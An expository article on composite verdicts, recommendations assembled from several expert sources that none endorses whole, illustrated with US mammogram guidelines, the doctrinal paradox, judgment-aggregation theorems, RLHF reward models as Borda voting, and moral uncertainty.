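# Composite verdicts that no expert tradition endorses

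## What a composite verdict is

A composite verdict is a recommendation that someone assembles from several expert sources and that none of those sources would give as a whole. The sources can be medical societies, schools of religious law, national legal systems or moral theories. Each is a source tradition, which means it has worked out answers to many related questions, and those answers are often consistent with one another. Muslim jurists call one form of the problem talfiq, the combination of rulings from different schools of law within a single act. Social choice theorists, who study how groups reach decisions, have found it in majority voting on connected questions. It has recently become a practical problem for anyone who asks a chatbot a question, because the language models behind chatbots draw on many sources and return one answer.

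Breast cancer screening in the United States is an everyday example. A woman with average risk and no symptoms wants to know at what age to start having mammograms (low-dose X-rays of the breast) and how often to have them. Health groups disagree on both points. In *When should you get a mammogram?*, Neergaard (2026) called the decision confusing and reported that some groups recommend starting at 40 or 45 and another at 50.

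The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel of medical experts whose grades determine which preventive services most American insurers must cover without a copay. It issued its current advice on breast cancer, the *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024), on April 30, 2024. *National policies for screening and early detection of breast cancer* gives the schedule as a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. In November 2026 the panel, with eight new members, met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. According to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), those recommendations concerned cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression, so the 2024 advice on mammograms stands.

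The American Cancer Society, a charity that issues its own guidelines, last revised its mammogram advice on July 23, 2026. It says women from 40 to 44 can choose to have a mammogram every year, and women from 45 to 54 should have one every year. From 55, they can switch to every other year or continue yearly.

Combining the society's recommended starting age, 45, with the Task Force's two-year interval gives a mammogram every two years from 45. Neither body recommends this schedule, though it sounds moderate and each half comes from a respected source. The Task Force recommends starting five years earlier, and the society recommends screening twice as often until age 55. A woman who follows the Task Force has eight mammograms before her 55th birthday, and one who starts at 45 under the society's guideline has ten. A woman on the combined schedule has five, because it pairs the later start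 with the longer gap.

Expert groups do endorse the opposite combination, yearly screening from age 40. The society offers it as an option, and the American College of Radiology and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centers, recommend it.

### Verdicts and positions

An issue is a question with a range of possible answers, and a verdict is a set of answers, one for each issue. For screening up to the age of 54, a verdict is a pair such as (45, two years). A source's position is the set of verdicts it accepts. A source accepts a verdict if it recommends that verdict or lists it as an option. A position can contain one verdict or many. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, for instance, accepts both yearly and two-yearly screening from 40.

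A verdict meets the condition of whole-answer endorsement if at least one source's position contains it. A patchwork verdict fails this condition even though each of its parts appears in some source's position. If the positions are P₁, P₂ and so on, a verdict v is a patchwork if no P contains v but, for every issue j, some P contains a verdict that gives the same answer to j as v does.

| Body | Schedules accepted up to age 54 | Accepts every two years from 45? |
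|---|---|---|
| USPSTF | From 40, every two years | No |
| American Cancer Society | From 45, yearly; or yearly from an earlier start at 40 to 44 | No |
| American College of Radiology; National Comprehensive Cancer Network | From 40, yearly | No |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | From 40, yearly or every two years | No |

All of these bodies are American. *Breast cancer screening and early diagnosis in Chinese women* reports that the European Breast Guidelines suggest a mammogram every two or three years from 45 to 49 and recommend one every two years from 50 to 69. European experts therefore accept screening every two years from 45. Whether a verdict is composite depends on which sources are considered, so a schedule that combines two American guidelines can also match a single European one. If the person who combined them never looked at the European guidelines,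 the match is luck, but it still means that some panel has considered that schedule as a whole.

Much of the value of endorsement is that the body issuing a complete schedule has weighed its benefits and harms as a whole, revises it when the evidence changes, and has to defend it to critics. In the United States, an A or B grade from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force also requires insurers to pay. A schedule that no body has issued lacks these advantages, even if its parts are good.

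An intermediate verdict concerns a single issue whose answers lie along a scale, and it takes a value between those of the sources. For a woman of 45, the society recommends an interval of twelve months and the Task Force recommends twenty-four. Eighteen months would be an intermediate verdict, and no body in the table recommends it. Each part of a patchwork, by contrast, can be traced to a source.

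If the sources are all estimating the same quantity with some error, and a small change in the value makes only a small difference to the outcome, an intermediate value may well be nearer the truth than either extreme. This defense does not apply to a patchwork, because averaging does not address how its parts fit together.

### Linked issues

The fit matters most when the issues are linked, meaning that changing a source's answer to one issue changes whether its answers to the others are acceptable. Traffic rules are a clear example. British drivers keep left and go around roundabouts clockwise, while French drivers keep right and go around them counterclockwise. "Keep left" from Britain and "counterclockwise" from France are each the law in a large country, but combining them would send cars head-on into one another.

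One can test whether two of a source's answers are linked by fixing one at something the source does not favor and checking whether the other would change. For example, a British traffic engineer who was told that everyone will drive on the right from tomorrow would also reverse the direction of the roundabouts.

Starting age and screening interval are more loosely linked. Both affect how many mammograms a woman has, and more mammograms mean more chances to find a cancer early but also more of the false alarms and unnecessary diagnoses that the American Cancer Society counts among the risks. The Task Force's move to 40 rested partly on new modeling of benefits and harms, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*. The panel therefore chose a two-year interval for women who start at 40, and it might not choose the same interval for women who start later.

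The society's answers on starting age and interval are easier to separate. *Review of the New American Cancer Society Guidelines for Breast Cancer Screening* reports how firmly the society's experts held each one when they adopted the present schedule. They strongly recommended starting at 45, which signals consensus that the benefits outweigh the undesirable effects. They gave only a qualified recommendation for yearly screening from 45 to 54, meaning the evidence of benefit is clear but there is less certainty about its balance with the harms or about what patients value, so decisions may reasonably differ. The guideline paper, by Oeffinger, Fontham, Etzioni and colleagues (2015), describes a supplemental analysis of mammography registry data for questions about the interval. Experts who studied the interval separately, and were less sure about it, would probably still want a woman to start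 at 45 if she insisted on screening every two years.

### Three grades of non-endorsement

When no source endorses a verdict, the sources may have no great objection to it, have no view on it, or all think it wrong. These cases differ enough to need separate names.

A composite is *tolerated* if no source recommends it but at least one would allow it. Screening every two years from age 45 is probably tolerated, because the society's yearly interval is a qualified recommendation and the society also tells women to decide with their healthcare providers, based on their own circumstances and preferences.

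A composite verdict is *unaddressed* if no source would accept it but at least one takes no position on it. The experts may never have considered the question, or they may have considered it and found too little evidence. The American Cancer Society says there is not enough evidence to recommend for or against a yearly MRI scan for women whose lifetime risk of breast cancer is between 15% and 20%. A plan that includes such a scan goes beyond the society's advice but doesn't contradict it.

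A composite is *rejected* if every source would call it wrong, as both countries would with the left-hand, counterclockwise roundabout. The society recommends against MRI screening for women whose lifetime risk is below 15%, so it disapproves of a plan that includes MRI for them, rather than merely taking no position on it. If the other sources also disapprove, the plan is a rejected composite.

A composite verdict is graded by its most favorable source, so a verdict that one school condemns and another has never considered counts as unaddressed. Anyone who reports that grade ought to report the condemnation too. Grading is also difficult in practice because guidelines state what their makers advise but only occasionally what they would forbid. Placing a composite therefore often means guessing how experts would respond to a proposal that nobody has put to them.

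Whether a composite is a fault or a reasonable compromise depends largely on its grade. Negotiation ordinarily produces tolerated composites, since people settle for something other than what they asked for. The sources give no justification for an unaddressed composite, so whoever assembled it needs to argue for it themselves. A rejected composite is much harder to defend, because it relies on the authority of experts who would all reject it.

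### Invented facts, false attributions and new proposals

A composite verdict can consist entirely of genuine recommendations, so checking its parts one by one will not uncover the fault. Someone who checks "start at 45" will find it in the society's guideline, and someone who checks "every two years" will find it in the Task Force's. This distinguishes composites from plain fabrication, with which they are easily confused. If a chatbot supports its advice with a clinical trial that never took place, a search for the trial will expose the fabrication.

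Misattribution is a separate error that often accompanies a composite verdict. The sentence "The American Cancer Society recommends a mammogram every two years from 45" misreports the society's advice, whatever the merits of the schedule. Misattribution also occurs without a composite, as when someone credits the society's yearly schedule to the Task Force. And someone can present a composite without misattributing it by naming no organization. The phrase "guidelines recommend" is a borderline case, since it names no organization but still implies that some guideline contains the whole schedule.

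An openly labeled new proposal is different again. In April 2026 the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, updated its advice. *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026) drew on guidelines from national developers around the world. NEJM Clinician describes it as combining systematic reviews that the Task Force had used with material from Canadian and European organizations. The ACP reaffirmed a starting age of 50, ten years later than the Task Force's, and told clinicians to discuss risk, values and preferences with women in their forties.

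Nobody could mistake the college's guidance for the Task Force's advice. The college put its name to the guidance, described its method and can answer for the outcome. Publishing also made its conclusion a source position, so a doctor who repeats it today meets the condition of whole-answer endorsement. A chatbot cannot give a schedule that standing, but it can be just as open by telling the user that the age comes from one body and the interval from another, and that neither recommends the combination.

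### How language models lose the source

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from a vast amount of text. The training software has the model predict how each passage continues, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the real one more probable. The training text mixes guidelines with news stories, hospital leaflets and forum posts, and nothing in the basic procedure links a recommendation to the body that issued it. The model can learn that link from patterns in the text, but the text often leaves it unclear. Neergaard's article, for example, opens by referring to "some health groups" and "another" without naming them. Outdated recommendations also remain in the training text. *Breast cancer screening and early diagnosis in Chinese women*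 gives the Task Force's starting age as 50, which was correct before 2024, so the training text for a model that learns from both that article and newer ones contains two starting ages for the same body.

Retrieval-augmented generation supplements what a model learned in training with passages found by a search. In a common design, software cuts documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. This makes the source of a recommendation easier to preserve, because the software can pass along each document's name and date, but cutting up the document can also separate the recommendation from its source. On the American Cancer Society's page, the society's name doesn't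 appear in the line recommending a mammogram every year for women from 45 to 54, or in the line saying that women can switch to every other year at 55. If the model receives these lines without their headings, alongside the Task Force's, it has several ages and intervals from which to pick one of each. It could even produce "every two years from 45" from the society's page alone, by dropping the condition that women be 55 before they switch to every other year.

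## Proofs that combining sources can yield a result all of them reject

A fair vote among experts who each hold consistent views can produce a composite they all reject. The standard example is a court of three judges deciding whether a defendant must pay damages for an accident. Damages are due only if three premises hold: the defendant had a duty to take care (p), the defendant was negligent (q), and the negligence caused the harm (r).

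| | p: duty | q: negligence | r: causation | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of three judges accepts two of the three premises required for liability, rejects the other, and therefore finds no liability. But two judges accept each premise. If the court votes on the premises, it accepts all three, which is a patchwork verdict. Applying the law to that verdict adds a finding of liability that every judge rejects, and the court orders the defendant to pay. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, used this case to ask when voting on reasons can respect a unanimous conclusion.

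This can happen because the three majorities are different pairs of judges. Any two majorities of the same group share a member, so with only two premises at least one judge would accept both, but three majorities may have nobody in common. If more than 1 − 1/K of the judges accept each of K premises, then fewer than 1/K reject each one, so at least one judge must accept them all. For three premises, this requires more than two thirds of the judges, which on a bench of three means all of them. No premise in the table has that much support, so a court that required it would reject all three premises and find no liability. Every judge would agree with that outcome, but the full answer would still be a composite because no judge rejects all three premises.

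If three judges each decided three premises by coin toss, majorities would accept all three premises while every judge rejected the conclusion that requires them all in 6 of the 512 possible cases, or about 1.2%. Real opinions are not formed at random, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how much such conflicts matter in practice.

### From courts to ballots

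In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to a milder conflict, later called the doctrinal paradox. In their best-known example, a court must find against a defendant if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One of three judges accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only that there was a breach, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each premise, but only one judge finds the defendant liable. The court therefore finds the defendant liable if it votes on each premise separately, but not if it votes directly on liability.

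Here the vote on premises gives a verdict that one judge holds as a whole, but no judge holds all three majority opinions, namely that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, which *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes. The defendant was entitled to a new trial if his confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. The idea is older than its name, and *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

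Elections can produce the same pattern without any legal doctrine. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that when voters decide three propositions separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for. This can happen with only three voters who vote as the judges did, with propositions in place of premises. If one votes yes-yes-no, another yes-no-yes, and the third no-yes-yes, all three propositions pass even though nobody voted for all three.

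Brams and colleagues also found a real case in about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots from November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. No voter had chosen the combination that won in the county. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions have more than 268 million possible combinations of answers. The vote on three related environmental bond proposals is stronger evidence. The county's voters approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen. It ranked fifth out of eight, far behind approving all three (26%) and rejecting all three (25%).

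The ballots don't show what voters thought of the combination that won. Someone who wanted all three bonds may have been content with two. So voters may tolerate a combination that none of them chose, reject it, or not have considered it. The judges' opinions on liability, however, clearly show that they reject it.

### The List and Pettit theorem

Majority voting is only one way of combining judgments, and one might hope that a cleverer method would avoid these results. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that a large class of methods cannot. Their theorem founded the theory of judgment aggregation. It concerns a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as the compound "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are *complete* (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation), *consistent*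 (the person never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (the person accepts whatever follows from the rest). The theorem says that no method can guarantee group judgments with these same properties while meeting three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the method works for every possible combination of such personal judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

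Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so two propositions with equally many supporters must both pass or both fail. If one of three people accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q, then P, Q, and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each. If all three propositions pass, the group contradicts itself. If all three fail, completeness requires the group to accept "P and Q", since it has not accepted the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group has rejected, so it contradicts itself again.

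The proof extends to larger groups if everyone beyond the first three alternates between accepting both P and Q and accepting neither. In an odd-sized group, the three propositions still have equal support, so the same argument applies. In an even-sized group, "P and Q" ties with its negation, so the group must accept both sides of the tie or neither, and either choice breaks a requirement.

The theorem is about contradictions, not unanimity, but two ways around it can also guarantee that at least one member endorses the group's whole answer. One is to give up universal domain and assume that the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If their number is odd, the person in the middle agrees with the majority on everything, so majority voting returns that person's whole answer. The other is to give up completeness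 and accept a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of the group supports it, where k is the number of propositions. By the counting argument used for the judges, at least one person accepts everything that passes, but the group reaches no verdict on the rest.

Later work has extended these results, for example to statements about what is possible or necessary (*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, 2026).

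### Medians and averages of linked numbers

Much expert advice consists of numbers such as doses, ages and thresholds. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), Dietrich and List showed that the problem persists when the answers are numbers. They imagine three experts forecasting a country's productivity, employment and gross domestic product (GDP). All three agree that GDP equals productivity per worker times the number of workers.

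| | Productivity per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's GDP figure equals their productivity figure times their employment figure, but this doesn't hold for the group's medians or averages. The median productivity times the median employment is 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The average productivity times the average employment is 3,090 billion, while the average GDP is about 3,016 billion.

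Dietrich and List's main theorem extends this result beyond medians and averages to any problem in which at least three issues are connected in a way that doesn't reduce to constraints between pairs of them. For such problems, no rule can meet six conditions at once. The rule must accept any set of consistent individual answers, always return a consistent answer, and treat all individuals alike. When the group divides between two complete answers, the rule must not favor one for its content. The group's answer on each issue must depend only on individual answers to that issue, which they call issuewise independence. Finally, the result must not change when one more person switches to it. Averaging fails this condition. If half the group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but if someone then moves from 10 to 15, the average rises.

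Dietrich and List regard issuewise independence as one of the easier conditions to question, since opinions about productivity and employment seem relevant to GDP. But they also prove that any rule that accepts all consistent inputs and is immune to strategic voting must satisfy it. Without it, an expert can sometimes shift the group's answer on one issue by misreporting an opinion on another. This risk seems small for experts who have published their guidelines and don't know who will combine them, so the case for giving up issuewise independence is stronger there than on a committee.

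### Rules that keep a source behind the answer

Requiring a combined answer to be consistent is weaker than requiring at least one source to endorse the whole answer. The finding of liability, which every judge rejected, is consistent because it follows from the three premises the court accepted. Proposed rules for combining judgments differ in which of these requirements they meet.

| Rule | Always consistent? | Does a source always hold the whole answer? |
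|---|---|---|
| Issue by issue: take the majority, median or average on each issue | No | No |
| Premise-based: combine views on the premises, then derive the conclusion | Yes | No |
| Conclusion-based: combine views on the conclusion only | Yes, but it gives no reasons | Not applicable: a majority backs the conclusion, perhaps for conflicting reasons |
| Distance-based: choose the consistent answer with the smallest total distance from the individual answers | Yes | No |
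| Global plurality: choose the complete answer that most individuals give | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship: always follow the same source | Yes | Yes |

Whether the premise-based rule matches some expert's forecast can depend on whether it uses medians or averages. For the GDP table, medians give 106, 26 and 2,756, which is Expert 3's complete forecast. Averages give 103, 30 and 3,090, which none of the experts predicted.

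The verdict of a distance-based rule can depend on whether the distance counts the conclusion as well as the premises. For the three judges, suppose the distance between two answers is the number of premises on which they differ. Accepting all three premises differs from each judge's answer on one premise, for a total distance of 3. Any judge's own answer differs from each colleague's on two, for a total of 4. The rule selects the smaller total, so it finds the defendant liable, against the judges' unanimous verdict. If liability counts as a fourth issue, the total for accepting everything rises to 6, while the total for each judge's own answer stays at 4. The rule then selects one of the judges' answers, after breaking a three-way tie, and finds the defendant not liable.

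Global plurality always selects an answer that some source gives in full, but it ignores partial agreement. It would have approved all three California bonds based on 26% of the ballots. When every source gives a different complete answer, as the three judges do, the tie-breaking rule determines the result.

In a special case, even medians preserve a whole answer. If, for any two experts, one's figures are at least as high as the other's on every issue, then some expert is in the middle on every issue, and the medians are that expert's figures. Dietrich and List call this condition comonotonicity. It fails in the GDP table because Expert 2 gives the lowest figure for productivity and the highest for employment. It also fails for mammograms because the American Cancer Society recommends starting later than the Task Force does but screening more often.

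### When a unanimous conclusion should bind

Nehring looked for rules for voting on each premise separately that never overturn a unanimous conclusion. When a conclusion requires every premise, requiring a large enough majority on each one works, as shown above. For more complicated decisions, this often fails. Suppose a panel approves a treatment if the patient meets at least two of four criteria. One doctor thinks the patient meets A and B, another A and C, and the third A and D. All three would treat, but only A has a majority, so the panel refuses. Requiring unanimity on each criterion gives the same refusal. If one doctor's vote is enough to establish a criterion, the panel can instead approve a treatment that every doctor would refuse. This happens when one doctor accepts only A, another only B and the third only C, because the panel then counts three criteria as met.

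Nehring proved a general result for decisions that require meeting at least L of K criteria, where K is at least four and L is neither 1 nor K. In these decisions, every rule that decides each criterion separately can overturn a unanimous conclusion, unless it makes one person a dictator.

Intermediate values can have the same effect. In another of Nehring's examples, two investors consider a project that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One investor gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and expects to lose money. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 50% for each event, which gives a 25% chance of both and an expected return of 2.5 times the cost. Using that average, the pair would invest even though both expect a loss. A geometric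 mean would give 30% for each event and 9% for both, so they would still reject the project.

A rule can also respect unanimity by letting views on one premise affect the result on another. Nehring's maxmin rule chooses the overall answer whose least popular part has the most support. It never overturns a unanimous judgment, but in Nehring's seven-judge example, the panel's finding on negligence reverses when two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, even though no judge changes their mind about negligence.

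On Nehring's account, whether it is wrong to overturn a unanimous conclusion depends on whose interests are at stake. If the two investors are spending their own money, it's hard to see why they should make an investment that both expect to lose on. In an example from List and Pettit, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss is bearable, but every employee rejects at least one of these points and opposes the sacrifice. Imposing it on them would also be hard to defend.

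But if the investors are trustees managing money for a child, their preferences matter only as evidence about what is good for the child. If the evidence for each event is separate, the trustees' estimates for the two events contain everything they know, so their conclusions add nothing. Nehring argues that the group may then rightly act on its combined estimates, even against a unanimous conclusion. This is the strongest argument that a rejected composite can be reasonable.

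Expert traditions resemble trustees because they advise on other people's lives, so their unanimous rejection of a composite doesn't automatically settle the matter. But Nehring's defense requires separate evidence for each premise, and linked issues don't meet that requirement. For example, someone who combines Britain's side of the road with France's roundabouts isn't pooling independent findings. The defense also applies to premises, while guidelines mostly publish conclusions, such as the Task Force's two-year interval.

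### Estimating a fact and choosing a rule of conduct

Combining opinions works best when there is a single fact to find. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a country fair. About 800 people entered, and their median guess was 1,207 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was off by 0.75%, far less than the typical guess. It didn't matter whether anyone had guessed 1,207, because the ox's weight didn't depend on what people guessed.

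Dietrich and List give conditions under which a large group's medians are likely to be correct on many issues at once. People must judge independently, and each must be more likely than not to avoid guessing too low, and more likely than not to avoid guessing too high. As the group grows, the probability that its medians are all correct then approaches 100%, and contradictions disappear because the truths are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List consider these conditions very unrealistic, because people share evidence that can mislead them all. Under weaker assumptions, larger groups still do better, but their reliability generally stays below 100% however large they become. Discussion can also help. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that language models from different companies improved their joint estimates by deliberating.

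Expert traditions are a poor match for Galton's crowd. There are usually only a few of them, and medical panels often read the same trials. They may also disagree about values as well as facts, in which case there may be no true answer for an average to approach. Proposals such as the moral parliament, in which delegates bargain on behalf of moral theories, are meant to settle such disagreements without averaging.

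Averages of recommendations can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose one guideline recommends a mammogram every 12 months and another recommends one every 24. Averaging the intervals gives a mammogram every 18 months. Averaging the rates, 1 and 0.5 mammograms a year, gives 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in either guideline favors one over the other.

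### Preference training as a hidden vote

Language models combine opinions in a less visible way during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots after they have learned to predict text. Human raters compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Software then fits a reward model, which gives each response a score, and trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the scores u(a) and u(b) into a probability that a rater prefers response a to response b:

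P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The formula assumes that a single set of scores lies behind all the comparisons, even though raters disagree and the reward model usually has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training on comparisons pooled in this way ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which, with four options, each voter gives 3 points to their favorite, 2 to the next, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. This is equivalent to ranking options by how often they win against a randomly chosen alternative.

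When the scores fit the data as well as possible, the number of wins the formula predicts for each response equals the number it actually had. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also had more actual wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this equality to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. He and others assumed that the formula was true of the voters, whereas the newer result covers raters who disagree.

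Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank four answers. A, B and C come from three schools of thought, and H is a hedge between them.

| | First (3 points) | Second (2) | Third (1) | Last (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | H | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | H | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | H | A | B |

H gets 2 points from each group, for a total of 6, while A, B and C each get 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. So H wins even though no group ranks it first. H also gets the highest score from the reward model. It beats each rival in two thirds of comparisons, and the best-fitting scores put it about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) above the other three, which tie. A chatbot trained only to maximize this reward would always give the hedge. In practice, training also keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behavior, so the size of the shift depends on how likely it already was to give H.

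Rankings don't record how much anyone likes H. Each group might consider it nearly as good as its own answer, or a serious error only slightly better than the other schools' errors. H would be a tolerated composite in the first case and a rejected one in the second, but its Borda count would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even though the information is a minor nuisance to most users and extremely valuable to the rest.

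They also tested reward models trained on two standards at once, using a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They checked the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response for 52.4% of these prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. When the researchers instead estimated a range of scores for each response and judged it by the low end, one version lowered the rate to 13.4%. That version judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, slightly below the 68.2% of the original model trained on both.

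The Borda count never selects a composite if every voter ranks the same alternative above it, because that alternative gets at least one more point from each voter. Issue-by-issue voting can select such a composite, and a result from Brams and colleagues helps explain why. They showed that this method is equivalent to scoring whole combinations, where each ballot gives a combination one point for every matching answer and subtracts one for every mismatch. In effect, this scoring treats people as preferring combinations that match more of their own answers.

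For the three judges, it is wrong to assume that each prefers the set of answers that matches more of their own. Judge 1 accepts duty and negligence but not causation. Accepting all three premises matches two of those answers, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1. Rejecting all three matches only one, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1. But a judge who cares most about the right outcome would rather reject all three, because the defendant is then not held liable. If all three judges think this way, they all rank liability below rejecting every premise. A Borda count over complete sets of answers would then never select liability, while issue-by-issue voting does.

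Real training only approximates the theorem's assumptions of unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. The protection also disappears if the better alternative is never among the responses that raters see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score each response by adding up its weighted features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and the weights that fit best overall can rank a response below a near-identical one that every rater likes less. The researchers' six-candidate example shows that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that giving some comparisons more weight than others in training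 can make the model's ranking agree with unanimous preferences again.

Other training methods amount to other voting rules, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) sets out which method corresponds to which rule. It notes that the Borda count favors consensus candidates and can pass over an option that a majority prefers to every other. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win head-to-head comparisons against any rival, corresponds to the voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one option beats every other by a majority, that rule always selects it. In the example with three groups of raters, that option is H, so a chatbot trained this way would still give an answer that no group puts first.

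## Arguments from moral uncertainty for and against compromise

The voting rules above combine recommendations regardless of how likely each source is to be right. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true can instead give each theory a *credence*, a probability that it is true. When the theories recommend different things, she can follow one of them or choose a compromise that none of them ranks first. Philosophers disagree about when such a compromise is the right choice. The clearest reason to think that a compromise is sometimes right comes from an example with no moral disagreement.

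### Jackson's drug case

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it without fully curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug.

An expert who knew whether drug B or drug C was the cure would tell the doctor to prescribe that drug, so no fully informed expert would recommend drug A. A is still the sensible choice, because it is nearly as good as the cure, while a wrong guess between B and C is fatal.

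Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give a moral version. Ten giraffes are in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking a shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. If the rescuer blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. Partly blocking both washes debris into the shafts and kills every animal. The rescuer is equally torn between Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which counts a canary's life as equal to a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's view that animals differ in moral status. The example assumes that a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe on Kagan's view.

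| | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

(The paper lists 16 and 8 for blocking neither shaft, but the survivors it describes add up to 18 and 9. The rankings are the same either way.)

On both theories, anything short of the best option is wrong, so blocking neither shaft and partly blocking both are each rejected composites under the grades set out earlier. But blocking neither achieves 90% of the best possible result on each theory, while partly blocking both achieves nothing on either. When sources accept only their own best answer, their rejection of a compromise carries little information, and the size of its shortfall is what matters.

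Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that moral uncertainty works like uncertainty about drugs. On their view, what the rescuer should do depends on which moral theory is true, whatever she believes. The usual reply is that she still has to act on the beliefs she has, so there must be better and worse ways to act on them. The four procedures below start from that reply.

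### Following the most credible theory

The simplest procedure is My Favourite Theory, in which the decision maker finds the moral theory she has the highest credence in and does something it permits. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. A single choice made this way is never a composite, because at least one theory permits it. For example, a rescuer with 51% credence in Singer's view would save the canaries.

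One objection to acting on the theory one finds most probable is that the result depends on how theories are counted. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives the other 10% to egoism. If she divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes her favorite theory. She must then do what egoism recommends, even if all ten versions of utilitarianism condemn it.

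Gustafsson and Torpman replied that two theories should count as one if she is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. This doesn't help if the ten versions agree today but might disagree next year. She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be permissible, so that the ten versions would again count together when they permit the same option. But Gustafsson objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that this rule can lead to cyclical choices.

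My Favourite Theory also gives no weight to how much is at stake. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory on which one option is slightly better, and 49% in a theory on which the same option is enormously worse. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take that option. Its defenders answer that the two differences in value come from different theories, and that nobody has shown how to measure them on the same scale.

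### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The next procedure assumes that such a scale exists. Each theory gives every option a number for its *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. The decision maker multiplies each number by her credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Standard decision theory handles uncertainty about facts in the same way, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend extending this method to uncertainty about morality in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

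For the equally torn rescuer, saving the giraffes scores 10, saving the canaries scores 12.5, and blocking neither shaft scores 13.5. The procedure therefore selects the compromise, as it would select drug A for Jill.

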